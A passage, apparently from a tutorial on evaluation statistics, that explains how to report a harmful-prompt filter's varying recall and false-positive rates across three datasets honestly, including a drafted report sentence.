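| C | 360 of 500 | 60 of 500 | 0.78 |

Recall varies by 22 points between these sets, while the margin of error within each is only 2 to 4 points. The company should report the range, because an average with a narrow margin of error would hide how much the result depends on the source. The line could become:

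"The filter flagged 72 to 94 percent of harmful prompts and 3 to 12 percent of harmless ones on three public datasets that it was not trained on. The 3,000 prompts are single English messages from 2022 to 2024, half of them harmful. We have not measured the filter's error rates on our own traffic."

Putting the 3 to 12 percent into the precision formula still wouldn't reliably predict how many flags in the product will be mistakes, because few harmless messages there will resemble harmful ones as closely as these prompts do.
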